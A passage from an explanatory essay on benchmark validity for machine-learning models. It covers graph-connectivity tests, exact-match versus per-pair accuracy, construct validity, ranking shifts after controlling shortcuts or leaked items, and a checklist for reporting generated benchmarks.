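Inspecting the weights can give more direct evidence. In their simplified transformer, Ye and colleagues could measure the algorithmic and heuristic channels separately. They also prove that if such a model has non-negative weights and is right on every graph within its capacity, the part of the weights that drives attention can't contain the degree heuristic. Perfect behaviour therefore does determine something about the algorithm in that architecture, but no sample of graphs can establish that a model is right on every graph within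 its capacity. A further experiment would be to delete the heuristic channel from a trained model and check whether its mistakes on separate dense groups disappear.

The same decomposition isn't available for most models. Ye and colleagues judged even ordinary transformers by their answers.

Studies of a network's internal state can have confounders too. In *Interpreting Supervised Pairwise Graph Representations* (2026), a graph network that read a transformer's internal state seemed to predict better than a baseline that used only confidence. Adding input length to the baseline raised its AUC to 0.840, compared with 0.839 for the graph network. Input length could be recovered almost perfectly from the internal state, so it was enough to explain the graph network's apparent advantage.

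### Single pairs and whole graphs

The choice of accuracy measure also matters. In the two-chain test, each graph has 190 pairs of nodes, of which 90 are connected and 100 are not. A model that misses only the longest path in each chain gets 188 pairs right, or 98.9%. A model that calls every pair connected gets 47.4%. Both score zero on exact match, so only the per-pair score shows that the first model was nearly right.

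Per-pair accuracy can also overstate a model's ability. If 19 of 20 nodes form one component and the last is isolated, a model that answers "connected" for every pair is right on 90% of pairs but gets the components wrong. Exact match counts that answer as wrong, so it is the better measure for a claim that the model finds the components of a graph. Per-pair accuracy, broken down by distance and by label, helps to explain the failures.

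Even a perfect exact-match score has a margin of error. A model that makes no mistakes on 1,000 random graphs could still fail on up to about 0.3% of the graphs from that generator, at 95% confidence. The result gives no such bound for graphs from another generator.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem when testing personality and intelligence, which nobody can measure directly. In their terms, a *construct* is the quantity a test is meant to measure, and the test has *construct validity* if its scores are good evidence for claims about that construct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 expert reviewers.

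About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon", for instance by separately testing any other skill the task requires. They also advise checking whether a model's errors correlate with confounders.

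Extra requirements can make a score understate the ability being tested. About a fifth of the benchmarks require a particular output format, and a model that works out the right answer but writes it in the wrong format gets no credit.

A generated benchmark is valid if its score reflects the target function and the target function represents the ability named in the paper's title. The tests in the table address only the first condition. Bean and colleagues discuss the second for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, a model might determine connectivity perfectly and still be bad at other graph problems, so its score wouldn't support a claim about "graph reasoning" in general.

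*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (*convergent validity*), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Two well-controlled generators of connectivity problems, for example, should rank models similarly, and neither ranking should just reflect how well the models count edges.

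Benchmarks for spurious correlations have failed the first check. Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, and NICO++, another image dataset, were both supposed to measure how well a training method prevents reliance on spurious features. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

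### Whether controls change the ranking

Several results from 2026 suggest that models often gain unequally from a shortcut, so removing it could change their ranking as well as lower their scores.

*What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) compares systems that write literature reviews and controls for the length of their reports. Among the systems that were given their references, AutoSurvey ranked first at full length. Its reports had a median of about 250,000 words, compared with 10,000 to 47,000 for the others. At matched length, it ranked third, and no system was clearly first. This is the most direct evidence because the comparison changes only one feature. However, length is a nuisance feature only if readers don't value the extra material.

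On the debiased VSI-Bench, InternVL3-9B rose from fifth to third of seven models. It had trailed the two models it overtook by less than two points, and it lost 2.1 points while they lost 6.9 and 6.5. The debiasing filters also changed the mix of question types, so it may have risen in rank because of the new mix rather than the removal of shortcuts.

Leaked test items can have a similar effect, though they aren't a nuisance feature. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models no credit for items that had leaked to them. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. The penalty is severe because a model might have solved some of those items anyway. A generator is a partial remedy because it can produce new items for each test.

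Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to confounders. In one version of Schmidt and colleagues' results, CWN has the highest score of the five networks on the unbalanced surfaces, at 99.9%, and in another it has the lowest, at 77.5%. A ranking this unstable is weak evidence about which type of network is better, however well the benchmark controls for confounders.

### Correlations that hold in deployment

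It can be reasonable to leave some correlations in a benchmark. If a feature predicts the answer where people will use the model, a model that ignores it will make more mistakes there. Brown and colleagues let designers accept a bias that their audit finds, and Bean and colleagues recommend test items that represent the whole task. A test of only conflict items would badly underestimate the everyday accuracy of a model that relies on a dependable correlation.

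Whether this defence works depends on the claim. To predict a model's accuracy in a particular setting, an evaluator should sample from that setting and keep its correlations. To claim that the model has learned the target function, the evaluator has to remove them. By the mixture formula, a model with $t = 0.52$ scores 97% where the shortcut is right on 93.75% of items, but only 76% where it is right on half. A user therefore needs to know how strong the correlation is in the new setting and whether it will last. The pneumonia classifier's correlation, for example, didn't carry over to new hospitals.

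Rare errors can also be the most harmful. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a power network has split in two. A rule based on the number of working lines may be right on most days but fail when two well-connected halves lose the few lines between them.

For synthetic benchmarks, the defence usually fails because it assumes that the benchmark's correlations also exist in users' data. Models are not deployed on four-node graphs with an edge probability of 1/2, for example. A designer who wants to keep such correlations has to show that they exist in users' data at about the same strength.

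### What a benchmark paper should report

Sampling error needs more attention than it usually gets. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *GraphNetz* (2026) notes that none of the major graph benchmark suites provides confidence intervals and corrected pairwise tests by default.

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be partly luck, and a confidence interval for each model doesn't fully account for this. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that luck inflated the winner's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points on 14 benchmarks. They recommend publishing the range of each model's plausible ranks. Their method assumes independent items, so an evaluator using matched pairs should treat each pair as one item.

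A paper that introduces a generated benchmark should report at least the following:

- the target function, the generator's code and settings, and any rule for rejecting inputs;
- the nuisance features examined, with their nuisance-only accuracy separately and together, measured on items not used to fit the guesser;
- accuracy on conflict items for each known shortcut, by label, with the number of distinct items;
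- results on a second generator and on larger inputs, with nuisance-only accuracy recalculated for each;
- accuracy per item, and exact match over whole graphs or pairs where the claim requires it;
- confidence intervals, and tests that compare models on the same items;
- the prompt or input representation, and how the scoring treats answers it can't read;
- the claim that the scores are meant to support, including whether it concerns the target function or accuracy in a particular setting.
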